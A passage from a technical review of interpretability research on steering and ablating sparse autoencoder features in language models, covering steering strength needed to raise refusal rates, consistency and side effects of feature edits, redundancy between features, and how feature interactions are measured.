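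Lin and colleagues try to separate the two cases by looking at what activates the feature. They compute the gradient of its activation with respect to the embedding of each earlier token, square its length, and divide by the total to get a share $p(t)$ for every position $t$. The nonlocality of the feature is the entropy of these shares,

$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t) .$$

Nonlocality is zero if a single token determines a feature's activation, and 7 bits if 128 tokens contribute equally. In pairs of one context-dependent and one token-driven reasoning feature, the context-dependent feature had higher nonlocality 73% to 84% of the time. Other researchers had used some features to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Most of the effective ones had low nonlocality and responded to position in the text, so they probably do not recognise harmful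 intent.

Nonlocality describes a feature's inputs, and Lin and colleagues do not expect it to predict steering in general. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, steering with high-nonlocality features raised accuracy on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark by 4.6 points, compared with 3.8 points for low-nonlocality features and 3.6 for random ones. Random features produced more than three quarters of the gain seen with high-nonlocality features, so most of that gain did not depend on which features they selected.

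## What makes a feature steerable

Almost any strong edit changes what a model writes, but a user who wants control needs the effect to go in the intended direction, appear at a strength that leaves the text readable, be similar across contexts, and come with few side effects. Failing just one of these requirements can make a feature unusable.

### Four ways to fail

The layer-18 feature whose top token is "contact" fails on direction because it produces "lenses". It would be useless for a story about first contact even if it worked after every prompt, kept the text fluent, and changed nothing else. An effect with the wrong sign is less of a problem because the user can try steering the opposite way.

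Strength can be the obstacle to steering. For example, a feature might make refusals of harmful requests slightly more likely on every prompt and change nothing else. If it needs a strength of 10 to produce a noticeable number of refusals, but the model's text breaks down at 8, no strength works.

Another refusal feature might take effect at a strength of 3, keep the text fluent and have no side effects, but raise the chance of refusal on three quarters of the prompts and lower it on the rest. Its average effect would look good, but a user could not rely on it for any particular prompt.

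*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), a study of a model that writes radiology reports, found that side effects were the most common of these problems. It recorded whether steering changed a report in the intended respect, in other respects, in both or in neither. Unintended changes were more common than intended ones overall, and with one feature 27.4% of the reports had both. A feature that reliably adds the right finding to a fluent report is still dangerous if it alters other findings. However, some of the unintended changes come from the comparison method, because if the original report was vague (e.g. "No significant interval change") and the steered one is detailed, the added details count as side effects.

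### The strength needed for a fixed effect

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how hard someone has to push a feature before a model refuses noticeably more requests. They then asked whether the SAE's weights alone could predict this strength. They tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with the following procedure for each dictionary:

1. Compare how often each feature is active on prompts from a safety benchmark and on neutral text, and keep the 300 features with the largest difference.
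2. Clamp each of these at a reference strength and compute the shift in the next-token distribution, $\delta = \lVert p_{\text{steered}} - p_{\text{unsteered}} \rVert_1$. Discard features with a shift below 0.01.
3. Add each remaining feature's direction at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20, and record the refusal rate $B(s)$ on 100 prompts from the benchmark.
4. Define the required strength as the lowest one that raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points:

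$$s^* = \min\{s : B(s) - B(0) \ge 0.10\}.$$

Step 2 removes only features with almost no effect. A shift of 0.01 means half a percentage point of probability has moved from some tokens to others. Unlike the output score, this measure counts changes to any token. All 300 features passed in Llama. In the Gemma models, 75 or 100 remained, and the round number suggests there was also a cap.

In Gemma 2 2B at layer 20, 88 of 100 features reached the 10-point threshold with the smaller dictionary, 62 of them at a strength of 2 or 3. The median required strength was 3 in this setup and 5 in Llama.

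A feature's usable range runs from the required strength to the strength at which the text breaks down. Khan and colleagues do not measure this upper limit for each feature. They discard answers that have fewer than five tokens, repeat a token more than 15 times in a row, or have a perplexity above about 148 under the unsteered model. At layer 20, this filter removed about 24% of the answers. Because they compute the refusal rate from the remaining answers, a feature could qualify at a strength that ruins most of the text. For example, if the filter discarded 80 of 100 answers and 12 of the remaining 20 were refusals, the refusal rate would be 60%.

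### Predicting the strength from decoder directions

The two main predictors need only the decoder weights. One is a feature's highest cosine similarity to any other decoder direction. The other, neighbour density, is the average similarity to the 50 nearest directions:

$$\text{density}(i) = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{j \in N_{50}(i)} \cos(d_i, d_j).$$

The table gives the rank correlation between neighbour density and required strength. A negative value means that features with closer neighbours need less strength. The table leaves out layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, where the text collapsed at many strengths.

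| Model and layer | Dictionary size | Never reached the threshold | Correlation, all features | Correlation, without those that never reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 20 | 16,384 | 12% | −0.206 | −0.288 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 20 | 65,536 | 11% | −0.394 | −0.435 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 22 | 16,384 | 27% | −0.222 | −0.512 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 20 | 16,384 | 2.7% | −0.523 | −0.546 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 36 | 16,384 | 46% | −0.258 | −0.327 |
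| Llama 3.1 8B, 15 | 131,072 | 0% | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 23 | 131,072 | 0% | −0.220 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3 8B, 18 | 32,768 | 13% | 0.275 | about 0.01 |

Khan and colleagues emphasise the correlation of −0.546, which excludes features that never reached the threshold. The correlation over all features is more relevant, because someone screening features before steering cannot know which ones to exclude. It is around −0.2 in most of these settings, and at layer 22 it is less than half as strong as the correlation with exclusions. Using the highest single similarity as the predictor gives broadly similar results. A third predictor, how closely a feature's activations follow those of other features, was of little use.

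Geometry also ranks features by required strength better than it predicts that strength. Among Gemma and Llama features that reached the threshold, it ranked a feature with a required strength of at most 3 ahead of one that required more in 61% to 82% of pairs. But a regression predicting required strength from geometry explained at most 7% of the variation in held-out features.

Khan and colleagues suggest that a feature's neighbours, which have similar decoder directions, contribute to its steering effect. If the cosine similarity between two decoder directions is $c$, adding $s\,d_i$ also moves the activation vector by $s\,c$ along the other direction, so steering with one refusal feature would also move the activation along related features' directions. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were more aligned with refusal (0.129 against 0.038). However, the researchers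 defined the refusal direction as the average of the selected features' decoder directions, so features close to many of the others would tend to have neighbours aligned with it anyway.

The explanation cannot be literally true, because the model never uses the SAE when someone adds a direction to its activations. Deleting all of a feature's neighbours from the SAE would change the feature's density but not the effect of steering with it. At most, high density can indicate that the model makes heavy use of that region of activation space, for example if SAE training places more features in heavily used regions.

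The relationship also changed sign in Qwen, where features with closer neighbours were less likely to reach the threshold. Khan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training method, BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens. But the Llama dictionary also uses BatchTopK, and its correlations are negative. Their other suggestion, that the Qwen SAE's training data left out certain unusually large activations, may be more relevant.

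### Features that never reached the threshold

Between 2.7% and 46% of the Gemma features in the table never raised refusals by as much as 10 points. Khan and colleagues think that most of those at layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B need a strength above 20, because refusals fell substantially at a strength of −20, so the features do have some effect. This is weak evidence, since a strong push in almost any direction might disrupt refusals, and a larger positive push could just as easily break the text as raise refusals.

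Another result suggests that higher strengths would often not help. In one setting, the change in refusals at a strength of 5 did not significantly predict the required strength. If refusals rose steadily with strength, it should have, because every feature with a required strength of 5 or less would still be above the threshold at 5. For many features, refusals probably rise and then fall as the text deteriorates. A feature whose refusals peak below the threshold would have no required strength.

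Whether a feature counts as steerable also depends on how refusals are detected and where the threshold is set. Khan and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which found only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge recognised. A feature that makes the model refuse in different wording may therefore have missed the threshold. With the larger Gemma dictionary, 3% of features never reached the threshold when it was a rise of 5 points, and 30% never reached it when it was 20.

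They attribute the high share at layer 36 to the depth of the layer, but the strengths are not comparable across layers. According to Khan and colleagues, the push scales with the typical size of the activation vector, so the same eight strengths pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B as at layer 22. The range of strengths was too strong at one deep layer and apparently too weak at another, so the results provide little evidence about deep layers in general.

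In Llama, by contrast, all 300 features reached the threshold at both layers. Step 1 had selected them only for being active on the benchmark's prompts, which is usually a poor guide to what a feature does. The larger dictionary may contain hundreds of refusal features, but a strong push in a random direction might also make this model refuse more often. The experiment did not test random directions, which would have distinguished between these explanations.

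### Removing one feature in many contexts

A refusal rate averaged over 100 prompts can hide large differences between them. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied such differences with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). They ablated the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how all the logits changed:

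$$\Delta_c = \text{logits}(\hat{x}_c - a_i d_i) - \text{logits}(\hat{x}_c).$$

Both runs start from the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}_c$, so the reconstruction error does not count as part of the feature's effect. The effect vectors $\Delta_c$, one per context, form a cloud. FEGA scales them all to the same length and tests the cloud for a series of shapes, from the most specific to the least. It first tests whether the average cosine similarity between pairs of effects is at least 0.80, in which case ablating the feature has an effect in nearly the same direction in every context.

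Hoang and colleagues applied FEGA to three SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 features. They looked at a factual group and a context-dependent group of features. An automated search selected the factual features for their role in changing the country that the model associates with a city. The context-dependent features are active on at least 90% of the examples in one of four tasks, such as repeating a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. The table adds up the results for the three SAEs and counts a context-dependent feature once for each task.

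| Shape of the cloud | Factual (10,632) | Context-dependent (239) |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| One line, with effects pointing both ways | 14 (0.1%) | 0 |
| Several distinct directions | 12 (0.1%) | 0 |
| A subspace of 2 to 8 dimensions | 1,417 (13.3%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| An average direction plus variation in 2 to 4 dimensions | 607 (5.7%) | 0 |
| Nearly one line, but neither of the first two shapes | 8 (0.1%) | 0 |
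| Diffuse | 2,589 (24.4%) | 74 (31.0%) |
| None of these | 5,960 (56.1%) | 159 (66.5%) |

Another 8,750 factual features had too few usable contexts to test. A single consistent output direction is very rare in both groups, at least by this standard.

The standard is strict. A feature with an average similarity of 0.7 fails the first test and may end up in the bottom row, though it could still be useful for steering. The effects also cover the whole vocabulary, including tokens the model would never produce in that context.

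The difference between the two groups is less certain, because some of it may be an artefact. FEGA requires only eight contexts per feature, and one of its tests is for an eight-dimensional subspace. Eight vectors cannot span more than eight dimensions, so a feature with exactly eight contexts will pass this test even if its effects are completely scattered. This can happen only to rarely active features, and the context-dependent features are not rarely active. The factual group is also very broad. In one SAE it began with 12,900 features, a fifth of the dictionary, and probably not all of them represent facts about countries.

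### Why a useful feature can lack a fixed output direction

Ablating a feature always moves the activation vector along the same line. The later layers then process that change together with everything else in the prompt. For a small edit,

$$\Delta_c \approx -a_i\, J_c\, d_i ,$$

where $J_c$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation vector in context $c$. The direction $d_i$ is the same in every context, but $J_c$ is not.

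In one task, a sequence of random words appears twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time. This word differs between prompts (in one it is "enlarged"). A feature that causes later layers to copy the word would promote a different token each time, so its effects on the logits could be almost unrelated across prompts even though it does the same job in all of them.

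Features of this kind can have a large effect on accuracy. When Hoang and colleagues ablated nine of them together in one SAE, accuracy on a task with made-up word labels fell from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating random sets of similarly active features left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Ablating a single feature may have a much smaller effect, because of redundancy among features.

These results suggest that FEGA's test is stricter than control requires. A user who wants more copying does not mind if the copied word changes, as long as the right word becomes more likely each time. A test of consistency should therefore measure the intended outcome rather than the entire vector of logits. A fixed output direction matters more to someone who wants the model to use a particular word or topic. But FEGA measures the effect of removing an active feature, whereas most steering adds an inactive one, and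 the two effects may not be equally consistent.

### Predicting stability and side effects

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added features to the activation vector and tried to predict how consistent the results would be and what side effects would occur. Duan tested 300 features in each of four models, using contexts where the feature was strongly active, contexts where it was barely active or inactive, and contexts chosen at random. In the main experiments, Duan added the feature's decoder direction at the last token with a strength of 1.

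Effect stability is the average similarity between a feature's effect in one context and its mean effect $\bar\Delta$ over all $n$ contexts:

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_c \cos(\Delta_c, \bar\Delta).$$

To measure collateral spread, Duan used a second SAE a few layers later and counted how many of a fixed set of frequently active features changed by more than 0.05. Dividing this count by the average length of $\Delta_c$ gives the collateral per effect, which prevents a feature from looking clean just because it does very little.

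Neither measure uses a target behaviour. If someone steers towards "hair", later features related to hair should change, but they still count as collateral. The effect size likewise includes unwanted changes in the output. The scores therefore measure how broad an effect is, and a broad effect may or may not be harmful. Cho and colleagues used the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong, which measures harm to the model's behaviour more directly. For their untested variant in Gemma 2 2B, this share was 44% on MMLU-Pro, about twice as high as on MMLU.

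Duan's predictors describe each feature before any steering. They include the lengths of its encoder and decoder directions, how crowded its neighbourhood is, how often it is active, which other features are active with it, and its direct effect on the logits if the later layers are skipped. A regression combined these predictors, and the table shows the rank correlation between its predictions and the measured values for held-out features. The baseline regression used only the strength of the feature's activations.

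| Model | Stability, all predictors except activation strength | Stability, activation strength only | Collateral count, all predictors except activation strength | Collateral count, activation strength only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.554 | 0.250 | 0.556 | 0.301 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.590 | 0.292 | 0.613 | 0.019 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.396 | 0.119 | 0.381 | 0.293 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.447 | −0.024 | 0.631 | 0.247 |

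The best single predictor of side effects varied by model. For the collateral count, it was crowding in GPT-2 (0.466) and the size of the direct effect on the logits in Pythia (0.391) and Llama (0.464). In Gemma, the strongest relationship was between the length of the encoder direction and stability (0.350). Part of the Llama result follows almost directly from the differing lengths of that dictionary's decoder directions, because adding a longer direction is a stronger push, which changes more features later on.

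The GPT-2 result suggests a trade-off, because Khan and colleagues found that features in crowded neighbourhoods usually need less strength to steer. If both relationships held in one model, the easiest features to steer would also disturb the most other features. Khan and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. In Gemma 2 2B, which both studies used, crowding alone predicted the collateral count poorly (0.172).

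### How useful the predictions are

Duan ranked unseen features by predicted cleanliness, which combines high stability with low collateral per effect. Duan then steered with the top and bottom groups on new text, using 25 to 32 features per group. Differences marked with an asterisk are not statistically significant.

| Model | Stability, top / bottom | Collateral per effect, top / bottom |
|---|---|---|
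| GPT-2 | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214* | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212* | 0.209 / 0.281 |

The ranking improved both measures only in GPT-2, where Duan used just the geometric predictors. Side effects fell most in Llama, by 26%, but even there the effects of the top features had little in common from one context to the next (stability 0.220).

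Comparing the top group with the worst features also overstates the method's benefit, since a user without the method would pick features at random. In Gemma, random features had a collateral per effect of 0.434, practically the same as the top group's 0.433. In GPT-2, the top group was significantly more stable than random features, but its collateral was not significantly lower (3.49 against 3.83).

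All of these results come from steering at very low strengths. Gemma Scope's decoder directions have length one, while Jørgensen and Hansen needed values of 100 or more to steer Gemma 2 9B. Duan tried strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 in GPT-2. The stability of the top group stayed at about 0.603 at all three, which suggests that the model was still responding almost linearly. At a strength of 2, the advantage in collateral was no longer significant. It is unknown whether the predictions hold at practical strengths. People who steer with several features at once have to vary the strength and the number of features together.

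Duan repeated the Llama experiment with 131,072 features instead of 32,768 to test how much the results depend on the dictionary. The predictors still beat activation strength by 0.266 on average, compared with 0.386 before. But the top group's collateral per effect was now only 15% lower than the bottom group's, and the difference was not significant. A ranking based only on direct effects on the logits improved stability but not collateral. With groups this small, some of the change may be due to chance.

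### Whether prediction can replace intervention

Duan fitted a new regression for the larger dictionary, using new steering measurements. This shows that the procedure can work again, but Duan did not test whether a regression trained on one dictionary can predict effects in another. Because the best predictors differ between models, someone with a new dictionary has to steer with some of its features before knowing which statistics are good predictors.

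Neighbour density needs no regression, but a user would still have to know whether dense neighbourhoods are a good sign, and in Qwen they were not. Khan and colleagues also used an intervention to remove features before they tested the predictor, and they considered only refusals. A user with a different goal would need to check the relationship again.

Prediction saves the most work when there are many features to score. Duan measured 300 features in 48 contexts each, which took 14,400 steered runs. Measuring every feature on a shortlist of 300 would take the same number of runs and make prediction unnecessary. For a dictionary of 32,768 features, the regression could score the remaining 32,468 with almost no further compute.

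The benefit of predicting cleanliness depends on how well the predictions correlate with actual cleanliness. If both were normally distributed, the top tenth of features by prediction would be about one standard deviation cleaner than average at a correlation of 0.55, but only about 0.35 standard deviations cleaner at 0.2. Selecting the top tenth by direct measurement would give 1.75 standard deviations. A prediction like Duan's could therefore help someone choose which features to test first, but the top-ranked features would still include too many poor ones to use without testing.

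A model fitted to interventions can also help change the edit. *STR* (2026) describes an earlier method, SAE-Targeted Steering, that learns how steering vectors affect SAE features and constructs a vector that raises the chosen feature with fewer unintended changes. STR itself learns from examples of behaviour that steering should not change. Such methods could make a feature usable even if steering with its original decoder direction has many side effects, so a poor score for that direction is not always a reason to discard the feature.

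## Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

A feature is necessary for a behaviour if removing it removes the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour. A feature can meet only one of these conditions. For example, the simile feature that Jing and colleagues tested did better than random features when they raised it, but not when they ablated it.

The two properties need different experiments. Let $F$ be a measure of the behaviour, $x$ the activation vector on a prompt where the behaviour occurs, and $x'$ the vector on a prompt where it does not. Then

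$$N_i = F(x) - F(x - a_i d_i), \qquad S_i = F(x' + s\,d_i) - F(x')$$

measure necessity and sufficiency. They use different prompts and push in opposite directions. The feature's own activation fixes the size of the ablation, while the experimenter chooses the strength $s$.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make the same distinction for patching in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying an activation from a prompt with the behaviour into one without it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. They point out that neither result implies the other.

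### Either feature or both

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between necessity and sufficiency with two small circuits, which also apply to a pair of features, A and B. In the first, either feature is enough to produce the behaviour, while in the second both are required.

| Edit | Active before the edit | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | A and B | Behaviour remains | Behaviour disappears |
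| Ablate A and B | A and B | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour disappears |
| Add A | Neither | Behaviour appears | Nothing changes |
| Add A and B | Neither | Behaviour appears | Behaviour appears |

The results for B alone are the same as for A. If either feature is enough to produce the behaviour, single ablations wrongly rule out both, even though either would work for steering. If both are needed, single additions wrongly rule out both, even though ablating either one would stop the behaviour.

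The outcome also depends on which features the prompt already activates. If a behaviour needs both A and B, and the prompt activates only B, adding A produces the behaviour. Steering a feature may therefore fail on a neutral prompt such as "In my experience," only because its partner is inactive. For example, a refusal feature might work only when a feature representing harmful requests is also active.

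Attributions fail in the same cases. Let the activations $a$ and $b$ of two features range from 0 to 1, with $F = a + b - ab$ if either feature is enough and $F = ab$ if both are needed. The slope of $F$ with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$ in the first case and $b$ in the second. If either feature is enough, the slopes are 0 when both are fully active, so the attribution for ablation is 0 for both features. If both are needed, the slopes are 0 when neither is active, so the attribution for steering is 0 for both features.

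*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the two tests together to distinguish such cases, though it studies connections between components such as attention heads rather than SAE features. A connection that only the removal test detects belongs to a "both" case, and one that only the restoration test detects belongs to an "either" case. If both tests detect it, its contribution adds to the others. The two tests need comparable thresholds, because an additive connection that passes one and narrowly misses the other is misclassified. Chen and colleagues found that "either" cases typically link backup paths for the same function, while "both" cases often join paths with different functions.

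Ablating features one after another, without restoring them, finds only one feature of an "either" pair, in which each feature alone is enough to produce the behaviour. Ablating A first changes nothing because B is still active, so the search discards A. Ablating B then stops the behaviour, so the search keeps B. In the opposite order, it would keep A and discard B.

Sets of features raise the same problem. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the output is the sum of two parts. One part needs both A1 and A2, and the other needs either A3 or A4:

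| Set | Output if only this set remains | Output after removing this set |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 2 | 1 |
| A1, A3, A4 | 1 | 0 |

The top set can produce the full output alone, but removing it still leaves half the output. The faithfulness score that Marks and colleagues used for feature circuits measures the quantity in the middle column, so a circuit can get a perfect score and still omit a backup feature.

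Redundancy in real models is usually only partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components replaced about 70% of an ablated component's contribution. The measured effect of the ablation is then only about 30% of that contribution, which may not pass a threshold.

### Ablating features for single tokens

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran the largest of these ablation tests. (The team includes the developers of CorrSteer.) They chose features that respond to one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan" and "MANHATTAN", because it is clear which token such a feature should affect. They tested eight combinations of a model and an SAE family:

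1. Select features whose decoder direction is much closer to one token's embedding than to any other's.
2. Run the model on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens and zero-ablate each feature wherever it is active.
3. Record the average change in the logit of the feature's token.
4. Compare it with the change from ablating random features of similar activation strength from the same SAE.

Seven of the eight combinations covered every available layer, for a total of 208 layers. The single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than the controls in 178 of those layers. They also did so in the eighth combination, which covered a single layer of GPT-2. The next table shows the other seven. LlamaScope is an open collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B.

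| Model | SAE family | Significant layers | Median logit change | "Recovery" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% |
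| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% |

Cho and colleagues call these effects evidence of necessity, but most are tiny. A logit change of −0.0024 lowers a token's odds by about 0.2% if the other logits stay the same. The change in Llama lowers the odds by 31%, which is substantial, but the model can still produce the token. Across all models, ablation changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of the features for numbers but 13% of those for ordinary nouns.

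The random controls are also a weak comparison, since there is no reason to expect a random feature to affect the chosen token. Cho and colleagues therefore made a stricter comparison with the controls whose decoder directions were closest to the token's embedding. The single-token features still had significantly larger effects in eight of nine layers. But in layer 1 of Llama, the average loss was 1.908 for the single-token features and 1.318 for these controls, so much of the effect there is not specific to single-token features.

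When a feature is active on its own word, the logits at that position are for the next token, so the test measures whether the model has become less likely to repeat the word immediately. Users rarely want to control this behaviour.

### Damage by depth

In Gemma 2 2B, the damage from ablation rises with depth. The Spearman rank correlation between layer and damage is 0.97 for the BatchTopK SAEs and 0.70 for Gemma Scope. With BatchTopK, ablation lowered the logit by an average of 0.006 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.182 in the last quarter, a 30-fold increase. With Gemma Scope, the averages were 0.020 and 0.262, a 13-fold increase.

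This pattern is not general. The ratio is only 3 to 4 in Gemma 3 1B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the damage peaks at 1.83 in layer 1 and falls to about 0.1 by layer 30. One possible reason is that Gemma models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, while Llama 3.1 8B uses separate matrices. In Gemma models, a decoder direction that resembles a token's embedding therefore also raises that token's logit directly, and late in the network few layers remain to change it.

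Cho and colleagues also report that ablations in early layers cause 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers that follow as ablations in late layers do. If this total is a sum over the following layers, most of the difference could arise because early layers have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has on average seven to nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter.

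### What "recovery" measures

To test whether other features compensate for an ablated one, Cho and colleagues apply the logit lens at the layer of the ablation, before and after the edit. A feature counts as recovered if its token's rank stays within twice the original value, with a floor of 5 for tokens near the top.

The term "recovery" is misleading because subtracting $a_i d_i$ leaves all other contributions at that layer unchanged. The measure therefore shows how much support for the token the rest of the vector already contained. It also does not distinguish redundant features from irrelevant ones. The random controls "recovered" at least 99.96% of the time, presumably because they had never supported the token.

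The Llama 3.1 8B features have the largest median effect on the final logit in the table, but they also have the highest recovery rate and are almost entirely redundant by that measure. A claim that a feature is necessary therefore has to specify which output is affected and where the effect is measured.

### Differences between dictionaries

According to the abstract, features from Gemma Scope and BatchTopK are causally important while those from LlamaScope are redundant, on the same base model. But Cho and colleagues used LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, which is based on Llama, and the other two families only on Gemma models, so the contrast may come from the language models and not the SAEs. Across 627 pairs of Gemma features for the same token, recovery was 67.5% with BatchTopK and 65.6% with Gemma Scope, and the difference was not significant.

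Comparisons within one model give better evidence that the dictionary matters. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, the Gemma Scope and BatchTopK dictionaries both have a feature for "al", as in "et al." Ablating it lowered the logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK.

Cho and colleagues also compared four SAEs at layer 1 that keep a fixed number of features active. The average loss per ablated feature fell from 0.152 with 25 active features to 0.036 with 100. This would happen if the same information were spread over more features, so that each mattered less. SAEs that use a threshold instead showed no such trend. Still, a failed ablation can reflect how a particular SAE divides up the activation vector, and the same test may succeed with another SAE of the same layer.

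### The case for steering in both directions

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) study how Gemma 3 4B represents the speaker of a text, who may be the model's usual Assistant, a role-play persona or a character in a story. They argue that ablation often understates what a feature does, and give two reasons for avoiding it. Several features may carry the same information because of splitting or redundancy, and the model can read that information from other tokens where the feature is not ablated. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it.

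That check alone does not prove their point, because ablation would also have no effect if the link were wrong. But their reasons are sound, and steering avoids both problems because it adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies. They steered at every token with twice each feature's peak activation, in either the positive or the negative direction. Three samples per prompt and direction, over 12 prompts, gave 72 texts per feature. These texts formed six groups of 12, one for each combination of prompt type and direction. They kept a feature only if at least 10 of the 12 texts showed its effect in two or more groups.

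Steering in both directions revealed effects that ablation would probably have missed. Adding layer-9 feature 133 makes role-play and stories more literary. Subtracting it makes the characters simpler and brings back the Assistant's manner, often with an introductory remark before the story. The feature is active in only 4.3% of ordinary Assistant replies, so ablating it there would usually change nothing.

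However, negative steering is not a stronger form of ablation. If a feature has activation $a$ and peak $m$, ablation reduces its contribution to zero, while this edit reduces it to $a - 2m$. Since $a$ is at most $m$, the result is $-m$ or lower, which the SAE can never produce because its activations are never negative. The text may change because of this overshoot, even if the original behaviour did not depend on the feature.

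Danilov and colleagues caution that steering takes activations outside their normal range and that the fixed strength they use is a convention, so they interpret only the direction and consistency of an effect. In a control experiment with 50 random directions per layer, 72% passed the consistency requirement at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22, so passing it is weak evidence about a feature. The content of the effects is more informative, because none of the random directions made other speakers behave like the Assistant.

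They also tested weaker pushes, at a quarter and half of the typical peak. In most later layers, adding feature 133 or one of ten similar features moved the model's activations towards role-play, and subtracting it moved them towards the Assistant. At the layer where each feature worked best, the separation between the effects of adding and subtracting it exceeded the expected value by 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations of the results for random SAE features, so the weakest of the eleven was not exceptional. This experiment also measured a shift inside the model, not a change in the text.

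Ablation has no strength to tune, and *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of an image encoder, gives this as its reason for using it. A negative result from steering, by contrast, may only mean that the strength was wrong. The two tests also tend to err in opposite ways, since single ablations miss redundant features and strong steering can give a random direction a consistent effect. Ablating a group of suspected backups together can reveal redundancy, as when Hoang and colleagues ablated nine features at once and accuracy on their task collapsed.

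### Earlier tests of whole dictionaries

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, applied both ideas to entire dictionaries. GPT-2 had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with the right name. To test sufficiency, they replaced the activations $x$ with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and checked whether the model still preferred "Mary". To test necessity, they kept only the average activation and the reconstruction error,

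$$\bar{x} + (x - \hat{x}),$$

and checked whether performance fell as far as it did with the average alone. If it does not, the error still contains information that the model uses for the task.

SAEs trained on the task's own sentences did clearly worse on these tests than dictionaries built from labelled names and positions, and SAEs trained on general text did worse still. These tests can show that a dictionary has lost something important, but not which of its features to steer with. Makelov and colleagues addressed that question more directly by keeping or removing only the features they could interpret. In the task-trained SAEs, this often preserved or destroyed much of the model's performance.

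### What a claim of control must specify

Saying that a feature "controls" a behaviour can mean that adding it produces the behaviour, that removing it stops the behaviour, or that pushing in either direction changes how often the behaviour occurs. Only the first is needed to increase a behaviour, so a failed ablation is no reason to reject a feature for that purpose. Preventing a behaviour requires more than a successful ablation on a few prompts, because the model may still produce it by other routes. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) found that suppressed behaviour can return while the selected features stay fixed.

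A claim of control should therefore specify the edit and its strength, the layer and token positions, and the feature's SAE. It should describe the prompts, including whether the feature and its likely partners or backups were already active. It should also state the outcome, compare the effect with that of random features or directions, and report the effect's size, since a statistically significant result can correspond to a 0.2% change in a token's odds.

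The evidence supports the claim that, in Gemma 3 4B, adding feature 133 at twice its peak activation at layer 9 makes role-play and stories more literary, and subtracting the same amount makes the model sound more like its usual Assistant. It does not support the claim that the model needs this feature to play a role, and Danilov and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the feature is necessary or sufficient.

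## How interaction between features is defined and measured

The interaction between two features is the effect on the output of removing both, minus the separate effects of removing each one alone. Because the SAE's decoder is linear, removing both features changes the activation vector by the sum of the two separate changes. The effects on the output may not add up this way, because the layers after the edit are nonlinear. They rescale the vector, compute attention weights from products of its parts, and pass it through units that respond only above a certain level.

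For small edits $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$, it is approximately

$$\delta_i^\top \nabla^2 F(x)\, \delta_j .$$

This is the cross term from the same expansion in which Zhang and Wang found the curvature error of attribution patching. Each edit also has its own curvature term, which cancels out because it is part of that edit's separate effect. A model can therefore respond nonlinearly to every feature and still have no interactions, as with $F(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$.

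The choice of output can also create an interaction. Suppose the log-odds of a "yes" answer are −4, and each of two features adds 2. The log-odds are then −2 with either feature and 0 with both, so the effects add up. But the probability of a "yes" rises from 1.8% to 11.9% with one feature and to 50% with both, more than the 22% that adding the separate effects would give.

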